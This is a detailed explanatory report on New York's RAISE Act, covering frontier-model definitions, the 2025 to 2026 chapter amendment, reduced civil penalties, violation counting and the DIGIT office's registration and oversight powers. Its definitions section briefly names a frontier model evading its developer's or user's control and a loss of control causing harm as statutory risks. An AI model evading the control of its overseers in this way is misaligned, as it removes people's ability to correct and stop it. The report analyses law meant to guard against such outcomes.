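# New York's RAISE Act: how its enforcement was redesigned, and what the state can do to a developer that does not comply

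## What is the RAISE Act, and how was it rewritten after the legislature passed it?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law regulating companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. From 1 January 2027, the largest of these companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing the risk of a catastrophe. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, in most cases within 72 hours. If they don't comply, the state's attorney general can sue them for a civil penalty. Much of the wording comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the California act as the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from such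 developers.

The New York legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would replace it. She signed the replacement, which is rather different, on 27 March 2026. Both texts are called the RAISE Act, so in this report "June 2025 bill" means the original and "amended Act" means the replacement.

### What the amended Act covers

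Nearly every duty depends on the definition of *frontier model*. The New York State Senate's text of the amended Act first defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general use and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. Cooley notes that a model can therefore start below the threshold and cross it through further training.

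A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun to train one and intends to use that much computing power. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to write a framework. Smaller ones mainly have to publish a short report on each new model and report incidents. Companies that only use, host or build products on somebody else's model are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), another law firm's analysis.

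The Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so it covers a California company that offers its model to New Yorkers. New York's accredited colleges and universities are exempt to the extent that they do academic research on AI, and so is Empire AI, a public-private research consortium.

The harm that the framework has to address is *catastrophic risk*. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

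- by giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition is narrow. Ten thousand separate AI-run frauds that together cost $2 billion would probably fall outside it, because no single incident reaches the threshold. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Michael Borgia, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, told the Cybersecurity Law Report, in *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, that the words "foreseeable" and "material"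 let companies set aside risks that they can plausibly treat as immaterial or unforeseeable. The developer makes that judgment first, in its own risk assessment, which the state may see only later or not at all.

A *frontier AI framework* is the developer's own document on managing these risks. It must describe "in detail" how the developer handles ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. The developer must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The Act leaves the thresholds and mitigations to the developer, so a large frontier developer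 must comply with a standard that it writes itself and can change, provided it does so publicly.

Incident reports cover *critical safety incidents*, which are four kinds of event listed in the act, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Developers send them to a new office in the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers.

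### What the June 2025 bill covered

The June 2025 bill based its thresholds on spending on computing, whereas the amended Act uses revenue. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model counted as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations and the computing for its final training run cost more than $100 million at average cloud market prices. The bill also covered models made by knowledge distillation if that process cost more than $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one until it performs similarly. A "large developer" was a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on such training.

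The two tests select mostly the same companies today. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), an analysis by a firm that follows state legislation, concludes that both versions reach the most advanced developers. But the tests differ in some cases. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors and spent them on training, but had sold almost nothing, would have been a large developer under the June 2025 bill. Under the amended Act it is only a frontier developer, and does not need a framework until its revenue passes $500 million. The amended Act also covers training runs of 10^26 operations that cost less than $100 million, which the June 2025 bill would have excluded. Such runs become more likely as computing gets cheaper. A distilled model now counts only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

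The June 2025 bill defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through serious criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. The amended Act halves the casualty threshold. It also drops the bill's most demanding rule, which forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The framework replaces the bill's "safety and security protocol", a similar document that had to describe protections, cybersecurity and testing.

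The bill's sponsors took out yearly audits by an outside firm and special protection for whistleblowers before the legislature voted, as MultiState notes, and the text that passed in June 2025 contains neither. Accounts of what the governor removed still often include both provisions. Cooley, for example, lists them among the changes of 2026.

### How a chapter amendment works

New York numbers each new law as a chapter of that year's laws. A *chapter amendment* is a follow-up law that changes such a chapter on terms the governor and the legislature settled when the governor signed it. The procedure exists because a governor can only sign or veto a bill, not edit it. A chapter amendment lets her sign the bill and still get changes.

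The legislature does not have to send a bill to the governor as soon as it passes. Both houses passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025 but delivered it to Hochul only on 9 December, and she had until the end of the year to act. The delay left time for bargaining. According to MultiState, the governor then negotiates changes with the legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor, she signs the original bill in return, and the leaders introduce a separate bill containing the changes. The lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025) write in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that the governor agrees to sign rather than veto only if lawmakers revise the bill as she requests.

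The RAISE Act's chapter amendment rewrote the law, whereas many chapter amendments make only small technical corrections. Hochul had opened the talks with a proposal that nearly copied California's statute, and according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the final agreement kept that statute as its base, with a handful of stronger terms. In her approval message, Hochul complained that the bill passed by the legislature "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The bill that carried out the agreement was S8828 in the Senate, with an identical version, A9449, in the Assembly. One section repeals the whole RAISE article of the state's General Business Law and replaces it with a new one, and another changes the law's effective date.

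Most of the dates below come from the legislature's record of actions. The bill-tracking service PRIA reproduces that record in *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* for the original bill and in *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models* for its replacement.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 March 2025 | Assemblymember Alex Bores introduces the bill in the Assembly (A6453) |
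| 27 March 2025 | Senator Andrew Gounardes introduces it in the Senate (S6953) |
| 12 June 2025 | Both houses pass the amended print, S6953-B; the Senate vote is 58 to 1 |
| 9 December 2025 | The legislature delivers the bill to the governor |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs it, unchanged, as chapter 699 of the laws of 2025 |
| 6 and 8 January 2026 | The sponsors introduce the replacement, A9449 and then S8828 |
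| 28 January 2026 | The Senate passes S8828, again by 58 to 1 |
| 11 March 2026 | The Assembly passes S8828 |
| 20 March 2026 | The legislature delivers S8828 to the governor |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs it as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026 |
| 1 January 2027 | The amended Act takes effect |

Hochul signed the bill in December as the legislature had passed it, with the ban on risky deployments and maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. She and the legislators had already agreed to cut those figures to $1 million and $3 million, but the lower figures became law only in March.

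For this reason, legal commentary from that winter gives conflicting figures for the penalties. Berman and Oberfield, writing four days after the signature, gave them as $1 million and $3 million, the amounts in the agreement. Alston & Bird, a law firm writing in January 2026, gave them as $10 million and $30 million, the amounts in the statute. An analysis in the National Law Review distinguished the agreement from the statute, noting that the statute "as literally enacted" still had the old compute-cost thresholds.

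The agreement depended on political trust. If the second bill had failed, the December text would have remained law. Michael Atleson of the law firm DLA Piper told the Cybersecurity Law Report that developers would then have had to start preparing to comply with that text.

### The eight days in March 2026

Hochul signed the law changing the June 2025 bill's effective date eight days after that date had passed. The bill was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Ninety days from 19 December 2025 is 19 March 2026, and the state's online code listed that date, for instance in the New York State Senate's *Severability* (2025), the page for the old article's last section. Only a new law could move the date. The Assembly finished its work on that law, S8828, on 11 March, but the bill did not reach the governor until 20 March.

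The final section of S8828 makes the new effective date operative "immediately", which means on 27 March, and nothing in the bill backdates the change. On a plain reading, the old article, including its higher penalties and deployment ban, was in force from 19 March until Hochul signed its replacement.

The same final section contains a smaller ambiguity, because it replaces the old article with the new one on the date when the 2025 law "takes effect". That made sense in January, when the sponsors introduced the bill and the 2025 law had not yet taken effect. By 27 March it arguably had, and a determined litigant could argue that the old article survived after that day, or even that the new one dates back to 19 March. The state has adopted neither reading. The New York State Senate's *Responsible Ai Safety and Education (raise) Act* (2026) shows the new article in the code as revised on 3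 April, marked as effective on 1 January 2027.

Two entries in the Digital Policy Alert database differ on which version of the act was in force on 19 March. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force (SB 6953B/AB 6453A)* records the old text as in force that day, which fits the statute. *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the amended duties as entering into force that day "with grace period". This seems wrong, because those duties were still in a bill that the governor had not yet received.

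There is no sign that the eight days had any practical effect. Before the date arrived, Atleson said he did not think anybody in the state government was "treating that date as real", and he called the signed text a placeholder. Borgia expected most companies to hold back from serious compliance work. In theory, a large developer that released a frontier model that week without a published safety protocol broke the law then in force, and S8828 has no clause that forgives such a violation. But the attorney general would have to sue under a text that the governor and both houses had already decided to discard, and no such case has come to light.

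Since 27 March 2026 the state has treated 1 January 2027 as the Act's starting date and prepared for it. Hochul announced in September that New York would begin in November to direct large developers to register, according to the local news site Fingerlakes1.com (*New York plans November registration push for large AI developers*, 2026). By mid-November the DFS office had opened registration and Attorney General Letitia James had announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes (*New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

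## How did the maximum fines change from bill to law?

The maximum fine changed twice. The version that Bores introduced in the Assembly, here called the March 2025 bill, limited fines to a percentage of what the developer had spent on computing. Before the legislature voted, the sponsors replaced the percentage with fixed sums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The chapter amendment then cut those to $1 million and $3 million. In every version, the maximum for later violations is three times the maximum for a first. The fines are *civil penalties*, which a court or agency orders a violator to pay to the state without a criminal conviction.

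### The percentage in the March 2025 bill

Under the New York State Senate's text of the March 2025 bill, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 5% of the total compute cost of the developer's frontier models for a first violation, and up to 15% for any later one. "Compute cost" meant the price of the computing at average US cloud rates when training began, so a company that trained on its own chips for half that price would still have had to count the full price.

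The total covered all of a developer's frontier models, so the maximum would have grown with each new one. Suppose a developer trains one model a year, each with a compute cost of $500 million. Its maximum for a first violation would have been $25 million after the first model, $50 million after the second and $75 million after the third.

The developer calculated this total itself. It had to send the attorney general an updated figure every year along with an outside auditor's report. The penalty was a percentage of the cost "as reported by the large developer", so developers had a reason to report a low number. The bill forbade knowingly false statements in such documents and required a reasonable assessment of the cost, but people can honestly disagree about what belongs in the cost of training a model, for example whether to count an abandoned run. A developer that reported nothing would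 have posed a harder problem, because the court would have had no figure from which to calculate 5%.

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, a critique from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, put the possible fines at $5 million to $15 million. Those are the maximums for a developer that had just passed the bill's $100 million spending threshold. For a developer that had spent $2 billion, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

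The March 2025 bill also made it harder to avoid paying. It voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers. A court had to hold affiliated companies liable together if they had structured themselves to escape liability and that structure would have hindered recovery of a penalty. The bill also set a separate penalty for retaliation against whistleblowers, up to $10,000 per employee and payable to the employee. The June 2025 bill contained none of these provisions.

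### When and why the sponsors dropped the percentage

New York reprints a bill under a new letter each time its sponsors amend it. The New York State Senate's text of S6953-A, the first amended Senate print, already contains the fixed sums of $10 million and $30 million. The bill tracker FastDemocracy's *S 6953* (2025) dates that print to 3 June 2025, nine days before both houses passed the bill. The change may have come earlier, since another tracker, Open States' *A 6453* (2025), shows that the Assembly printed its own "A" version on 16 May.

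When the bill reached Governor Hochul, its maximum fines had been fixed sums rather than a percentage for six months. She negotiated a reduction in those sums.

The sponsors do not seem to have explained the change publicly. They may have been responding to criticism. *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to how the bill set its fines. But the letter also objected to much else, including features that stayed in the bill until the vote, so it is weak evidence of why the fines changed.

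There is also a practical explanation for the change. The "A" print deleted the duty to report total compute cost to the attorney general, and the percentage could not work without that figure. With a fixed sum, the state can ask a court for $10 million without first auditing a training budget or arguing about cloud prices. It is unclear whether the sponsors gave up the percentage because they wanted to drop the reporting duty, or dropped the duty because they wanted to give up the percentage.

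The "A" print still had the rules against avoiding liability. In the "B" print of 9 June, the sponsors removed them, along with the audit and whistleblower provisions, and added that the penalty should depend on the severity of the violation.

### The three scales compared

The table gives the maximum penalty for a first violation and then for a later one, assuming that the penalties in each version apply to the developer. The $100 million developer would need to have spent slightly more than that to fall under the 2025 bills. Under the amended Act, the attorney general could seek these penalties only from a large frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million.

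| Total compute cost of the developer's frontier models | March 2025 bill (5% / 15%) | June 2025 bill | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5 million / $15 million | $10 million / $30 million | $1 million / $3 million |
| $200 million | $10 million / $30 million | $10 million / $30 million | $1 million / $3 million |
| $2 billion | $100 million / $300 million | $10 million / $30 million | $1 million / $3 million |

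The fixed maximums of June 2025, $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, equal the earlier limits of 5% and 15% of compute cost for a developer that spent $200 million on compute. For developers that spent less, the switch to fixed sums raised the maximum, doubling it for those just over the $100 million threshold. For those that spent more, the switch lowered the maximum, and the reduction grew with compute cost. For a developer with $2 billion of compute cost, the maximum for a first violation fell by 90%, from $100 million to $10 million. The chapter amendment cut it by another 90%, to $1 million, or 0.05% of the compute cost.

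The percentage would also have adjusted automatically, but nothing in the amended Act raises the fixed sums with inflation or the cost of training. They will therefore shrink relative to developers' budgets unless the legislature changes them.

The last cut brought New York's maximum fines close to California's. California's act caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. New York's maximum is therefore the same as California's for a first violation and three times as high for later ones.

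### How a court would choose a sum below the maximum

None of the versions sets a minimum fine. The March 2025 bill and the "A" print did not explain how to choose an amount below the maximum. The New York State Senate's text of the June 2025 bill based the amount on the "severity of the violation". Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) shows that the amended Act keeps that test.

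The Act does not define severity or list factors for judging it. A court would presumably consider how much risk the failure created, how long it lasted and whether the developer acted deliberately. The Act also doesn't mention the developer's size or wealth. The attorney general could argue that a violation by the maker of a widely used model is more severe because more people are exposed to it. It would be harder to argue that a company should pay more simply because it is rich, which was roughly the effect of the March 2025 percentage.

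An incident report that arrives two hours late, with no harm done, might therefore bring a penalty of a few thousand dollars or none. The maximum does not rise with the damage. If a developer ignores its own framework and a catastrophe follows, the maximum fine for a first violation is still $1 million, although the developer may also face claims under other laws.

### The daily penalty for missing or false registration

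The amended Act adds a penalty that neither 2025 bill had. A large frontier developer must file a *disclosure statement* with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), the DFS office that administers the Act. The statement is a registration that gives the developer's identity, addresses, main owners and contact people. According to EconoTimes, developers have until 1 January 2027 to register.

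Under the New York State Senate's text of the amended Act, DIGIT may impose a civil penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file the statement or correct false information in it. DIGIT must first give the developer notice and a hearing, but it does not need to sue. It can decide whether to impose the penalty, but the $1,000 is not a maximum, and the Act appears to leave DIGIT no choice about the daily rate.

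The sums build up slowly. A developer that missed the January deadline and registered on 1 April 2027 would owe $90,000, and one that registered a full year late would owe $365,000. A developer that never registered would owe $1 million after 1,000 days, on 26 September 2029. That equals the maximum for a single first violation in a suit by the attorney general.

A developer that registered properly can still incur this penalty later. It must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of the model or the information changes materially. If a privately held company gained a new 5% owner and did not update its statement, the statement might no longer be "current," and the daily penalty could begin.

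The wording leaves some loose ends:

- **False information.** The penalty runs for each day the developer "fails to correct" a false entry. The count could start when the developer files the statement, when it learns of the error, or when DIGIT points the error out.
- **Unpaid fees.** Large frontier developers share the cost of running DIGIT through assessments. A developer that registers but doesn't pay faces no daily penalty, only "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This could mean the debt itself or a penalty of the same size on top of it.
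- **An undefined term.** The penalty applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement. The Act defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but it has no definition of a large frontier model. This looks like a drafting slip, and a court would probably read it as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

The daily penalty is in addition to any other penalty under the Act, so the attorney general can still sue a developer that pays it.

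### How many violations are there?

The $1 million and $3 million maximums apply per violation, so the most a developer could owe depends on how a court counts violations. The Act does not define "violation", "first" or "subsequent", and neither did the 2025 bills. No court has interpreted these words in the amended Act, which is not yet in force.

Suppose, for example, that a developer's framework requires an outside evaluation before every release. In February 2027 the developer releases a model without one. In March it announces that it followed its framework, knowing that it had not. In May a critical safety incident occurs with a different model, and the developer reports it after two weeks instead of within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek a penalty for any of these three failures, and she sues over all of them in one action.

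| How the court counts | Maximum under the amended Act | Maximum with the June 2025 sums |
|---|---|---|
| The three breaches are one violation | $1 million | $10 million |
| Each breach is a "first" violation | $3 million | $30 million |
| One breach is "first" and two are "subsequent" | $7 million ($1 million + $3 million + $3 million) | $70 million |

With the March 2025 percentages, the highest count would have been 35% of total compute cost (5% + 15% + 15%), or $700 million for the developer with $2 billion of compute cost.

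The $1 million total is the hardest to defend on these facts. The developer would have to argue that the release, the announcement and the late report all came from a single lapse. That is somewhat persuasive for the release and the announcement, which concern the same missing evaluation. But the Act lists failing to follow a framework and making a false statement as separate grounds for a penalty, and a company can easily do one without the other. The late report concerns a different model and a different event. A court that merged only the release and the announcement would count two violations, for a maximum of $2 million or $4 million.

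Whether the maximum is $3 million or $7 million depends on the meaning of "subsequent". The attorney general would argue that it means later. The breaches happened in February, March and May, so the second and third came after the first. The legislature could have limited the higher maximum to violations that follow a court judgment, but it did not. The amended Act also changed the 2025 bills' "any subsequent violation" to "per subsequent violation", which makes it clearer that each later violation has its own $3 million maximum. EconoTimes also reads it that way.

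The developer would answer that a violation is "subsequent" only if it comes after a court has penalized an earlier one. The usual reason for punishing repeat violations more heavily is that the violator ignored a warning. In the example, nobody had told the developer that it was breaking the law before it made its announcement or filed its late report. Courts also tend to read unclear penalty provisions narrowly. If the court agreed with the developer, the $3 million maximum would be unavailable in any first lawsuit, however many violations it covered. The attorney general would have to win one case and then bring another over later conduct.

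A developer could also reach the same $3 million by arguing that each duty has its own "first" violation. A first false statement would then count as a first violation even if the developer had already broken its framework. The text gives this argument little support because it refers to "a first violation" without tying it to a particular duty.

$7 million seems the better answer based on the wording alone. The developer's argument about warnings is serious, though, and a cautious company would plan for the higher figure while its lawyers argued for the lower one.

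The number of violations is also unclear when a single breach lasts a long time. If a developer ignored a commitment in its framework for 30 days and each day were a new violation, the maximum would be $88 million ($1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other 29). The legislature probably did not mean this, because the drafters set a daily penalty for registration but did not use that wording for the attorney general's penalties. A court would most likely treat the 30 days as one violation and consider the breach's length when judging severity.

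Violations are easier to count separately when they involve different documents. Every three months, a large frontier developer must normally send DIGIT a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer that misses four in a row has missed four separate deadlines. The maximum fine would be $10 million if the last three count as "subsequent" violations and $4 million if all four count as "first" violations. The developer could still argue that its single decision to stop sending summaries was one violation, which would reduce the maximum to $1 million.

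The attorney general can seek a penalty when a developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", but the phrase does not make clear whether several broken commitments count as one violation or several. A developer that skips an outside evaluation, leaves its model weights poorly secured and releases a model above its own risk threshold may have failed to comply once or three times. The answer may depend on whether the failures involved different models or different decisions.

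The Act does not cap total fines, so a developer with many separate violations could in principle owe far more than $3 million. This would matter most if a company refused to comply at all.

After a first penalty, a corporate group might also move its AI work into a new subsidiary, which could claim that its next violation was its first. The amended Act includes affiliates when it measures revenue, but it has no equivalent of the March 2025 clause that made affiliated companies liable together. General company law might stop an obvious evasion, but the attorney general would have to prove the evasion.

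DIGIT could reduce some of this uncertainty, because the Act allows it to adopt rules to implement the law. A rule might, for instance, count each missed document as a separate violation. But the attorney general brings the suits and a court decides them, so a developer could still dispute whether DIGIT has the power to determine how a court counts violations.

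## Who oversees developers, and how did that change?

In every version of the RAISE Act, only the attorney general can sue a developer for the main penalties. The versions differ more in who monitors developers. Under the June 2025 bill, developers would have sent their safety documents and incident reports to the attorney general and to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, the state agency that prepares for terrorism and disasters. Under the amended Act, they report to DIGIT, the new office inside the state's financial regulator.

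DIGIT registers developers, makes rules and can impose the daily penalty without going to court, powers that neither of those agencies would have had. But the Act gives it no right to see the parts of a safety document that a developer has blacked out. The June 2025 bill would have given the state access to nearly all of them.

| Task | March 2025 bill | June 2025 bill | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|---|
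| Receive incident reports | Attorney general | Attorney general and Homeland Security division | DIGIT |
| See the blacked-out parts of the safety document | Attorney general, on request | Both agencies, on request, except for what federal law protects | No agency has an express right |
| Check compliance from outside | A private auditor, every year | No one | No one |
| Register developers and charge them fees | No one | No one | DIGIT and DFS |
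| Make rules | No one | No one | DIGIT |
| Sue for the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

### How reports reach the attorney general

Under the New York State Senate's text of the June 2025 bill, a large developer had to publish its safety protocol before deploying a frontier model and send the published version to both agencies. The developer could redact trade secrets, for example, or details that might endanger the public. If the state asked to see the redacted material, the developer had to show it everything except what federal law required it to redact. A company could therefore have hidden its tests for weapons knowledge from competitors, but generally not from the state.

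That right covered only the protocol. Developers also had to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, but no clause gave the state access to those records.

The amended Act gives the work to an office within DFS that reports to the department's superintendent, but it doesn't mention DIGIT by name. Frontier developers send this office their incident reports, and large frontier developers also send it regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. DIGIT must review developers' incident reports. It must also let the public report incidents, but it can choose whether to review those reports.

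The attorney general now depends on DIGIT for these documents. DIGIT may pass them to other government bodies at its discretion, and it "shall consider" sending them to the attorney general "as appropriate", but it can decide against doing so. The Act sets no deadline for that decision and lets DIGIT take into account the risk to a developer's trade secrets.

This could matter in ordinary cases, such as when a developer learns of a critical safety incident on 1 March and reports it on 10 March. The report may be the best evidence that the developer missed the 72-hour deadline, but only DIGIT has it. Under the June 2025 bill, the attorney general would have received the report directly and could have seen that it was late.

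The two offices may avoid the problem by agreeing that DIGIT will forward everything, which the Act allows. The attorney general can also read whatever developers publish. But the public can't make up for a missed referral, because the Act exempts incident reports from the state's freedom of information law.

Starting on 1 January 2028, a year after the Act takes effect, DIGIT must also send an annual report to the governor, the legislative leaders and the senior members of two legislative committees. The report must include anonymized totals of the incidents DIGIT has reviewed and any changes to the law it recommends. The Act doesn't require DIGIT to publish the report, or to say how many cases it referred to the attorney general or how many developers it penalized. If only a handful of companies are large enough to register and the report describes one serious incident, many readers will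 be able to guess which company was involved.

### Which agency imposes which penalty

DIGIT, the DFS office that runs developer registration, cannot fine a developer $1 million. The attorney general has to bring a civil action and persuade a court to order that fine. News coverage can leave the impression that the financial regulator may impose it. For example, Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) describes a duty to register with the state, "with fines reaching $1 million for a single violation". EconoTimes describes the division of enforcement powers correctly, as does the law firm Davis Polk, which notes that the DFS office enforces some provisions and the attorney general others.

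DIGIT's own penalties cover only registration and unpaid fees. If a developer ignores its own framework or conceals an incident, DIGIT can't fine it and must rely on the attorney general to sue.

The attorney general may be able to seek up to $1 million from a developer that never registers. Her power covers a failure to "transmit a compliant document" that the Act requires developers to transmit, and a disclosure statement is arguably such a document. The developer would reply that the Act uses "file" for disclosure statements and sets a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for them. But that penalty is "in addition to any other penalty", which supports the attorney general's case. So the $1 million figure in the news reports may be right for registration, although the attorney general would seek it, not DIGIT.

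The smaller penalty is probably easier for the state to obtain. The developer can ask a court to review DIGIT's decision, but New York courts usually accept an agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. In a suit by the attorney general, the state has to prove its facts to the court.

### Registration and ownership

The New York State Senate's text of the amended Act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. DIGIT doesn't approve developers as a licensing agency would. No clause lets it reject a complete statement because it thinks a developer is unsafe, attach conditions to a registration, or cancel one.

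DIGIT decides what the form looks like. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could ask for more than the identity, addresses, owners and contacts that the Act lists. For instance, it might ask each developer to name its frontier models. A developer could object that every listed item concerns the company's identity, so any extra questions should too. The wording favors DIGIT, at least for modest additions.

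Private companies must disclose more about their owners than public ones. A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%. A laboratory wholly owned by a listed company would therefore name its parent, but an independent listed company would often have nobody to name. The threshold may be higher for public companies because federal securities rules already require most holders of more than 5% of a listed company to disclose their stakes.

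The Act does not specify how New York will use this information. The information could help DIGIT identify affiliates, whose revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold. DIGIT must publish a list of registered developers and must leave out their contact details. The Act does not require it to leave out their owners, so DIGIT may be able to publish those as well. Anyone will be able to check whether a well-known developer is missing from the list.

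### Who pays for DIGIT

Large frontier developers pay for DIGIT through assessments, which are compulsory fees that DFS charges to recover its costs. DFS already finances most of its supervision of banks and insurers this way. The advantage is that DIGIT's budget won't depend only on what the legislature is willing to spend each year.

The Act requires developers to pay "in pro rata shares" but doesn't specify in proportion to what. If DIGIT cost $6 million a year and six developers registered, equal shares would be $1 million each, the same as the maximum penalty for a first violation. If shares were proportional to revenue, the biggest technology companies would pay almost everything and a developer just above the $500 million threshold would pay very little. DFS will have to choose a formula, and a developer that dislikes it could challenge it.

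The assessments cover the cost of "administering the obligations imposed by this article". That clearly includes DIGIT's staff and systems. It probably does not include the attorney general's lawsuits, since DFS sets the assessments and a lawsuit is more naturally enforcement than administration. The attorney general, who can seek the large penalties, may therefore have to pay for those lawsuits from the office's ordinary budget.

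### How far DIGIT's rules could go

Section 1429 of the amended Act lets DIGIT adopt rules to implement the law "as needed". DIGIT also "may consider" further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The examples include information after a critical safety incident and "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". Neither 2025 bill gave any agency the power to make rules.

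A developer could argue that the phrase "may consider" lets DIGIT think about new reporting duties and recommend them to the legislature, but not impose them. DIGIT would answer that the phrase appears in a section titled "Rulemaking authority", where it would have little purpose if DIGIT could not adopt the duties it considered. DIGIT's reading seems more natural.

A rule on frameworks could restore much of what the state lost when the June 2025 bill was rewritten. Developers may redact documents they publish, but the redaction clause does not mention documents they send to DIGIT. A rule could therefore require each developer to send DIGIT its complete framework, even if it publishes only a redacted version.

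Developers might argue that such a rule exceeds DIGIT's authority, since the legislature included a clause on access to unredacted documents in 2025 and then removed it. New York courts sometimes strike down rules on these grounds. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court threw out smoking restrictions that a health agency had written after the legislature repeatedly failed to agree on any. DIGIT would have a stronger case than that agency did, because the legislature said developers could be required to transmit their frameworks, though it didn't say whether it meant complete frameworks.

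Confidentiality would also be a problem. The Act exempts incident reports and internal-risk summaries from the freedom of information law, but not frameworks. The general exemption for trade secrets would protect some of the redacted text, but a developer might still hesitate to hand over details of its security without a clearer promise of confidentiality.

DIGIT can also make rules that reduce what developers have to do. If a federal law or guidance document sets reporting standards for critical safety incidents that are at least roughly as strict as New York's, DIGIT may designate it as an alternative. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard must tell DIGIT and send DIGIT a copy of every report it makes to the federal authorities. If the federal standard becomes weaker, DIGIT must withdraw the designation.

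No proposed DIGIT rules were known as of early December 2026. New York agencies must normally give the public at least 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, so a rule proposed on 5 December could not take effect before February 2027. Unless DIGIT uses the state's emergency procedure, the Act will take effect without any DIGIT rules, and developers will have to work out many of the details themselves.

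### What DIGIT cannot demand to see

No clause in the amended Act lets DIGIT inspect a developer's offices, examine its records or subpoena its staff for documents or testimony. Each registered developer must name three contacts. The main contact is responsible for "receiving inquiries" from DIGIT and other government bodies, but the Act does not require anyone to answer those inquiries.

Suppose a developer publishes its framework but redacts the capability threshold at which it would stop a release, calling the threshold a trade secret. The developer must describe and justify the redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and it must keep the original text for five years. DIGIT may suspect that the developer hid the threshold only because it is embarrassing, and can ask to see the text. If the developer refuses, the Act gives DIGIT no direct way to compel disclosure.

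DIGIT could adopt a rule requiring complete frameworks, which would take months. It could also report its suspicions to the attorney general, who might sue, arguing that a framework with improper redactions is not a "compliant document". She could then demand the original through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can require the other to produce evidence. The duty to keep the original for five years is probably meant for disputes like this.

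The Financial Services Law, under which DFS operates, probably doesn't fill the gap. It lets the superintendent investigate and issue subpoenas, but these powers mostly concern financial products and the firms that DFS supervises under the banking, insurance and financial services laws. Those laws also let DFS examiners go through a bank's books. The RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law and does not extend the examination powers to AI developers, and filing a disclosure statement with an office in DFS does not make a developer a financial firm.

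DIGIT could argue that the legislature placed it in DFS so that it could use the department's general powers. This argument is weak for inspections, because the legislature could have written an inspection clause and did not. It is stronger for subpoenas when DIGIT is already holding a hearing about registration, because New York's rules for agency hearings generally let the presiding officer issue them. DIGIT could probably use a subpoena to find out whether a developer had hidden an owner, but it would be harder to use one to find out whether the developer had skipped a safety test, which DIGIT can't penalize. No court has considered these questions.

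The attorney general is better equipped to investigate than DIGIT. Under the state's Executive Law, she can issue subpoenas when investigating a business for repeated or persistent fraud or illegal conduct. That power predates the RAISE Act, which expressly preserves remedies under other laws. But DIGIT, which has few ways to investigate, receives the confidential reports, and the attorney general sees them only if DIGIT forwards them.

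### The lost audits and employee protections

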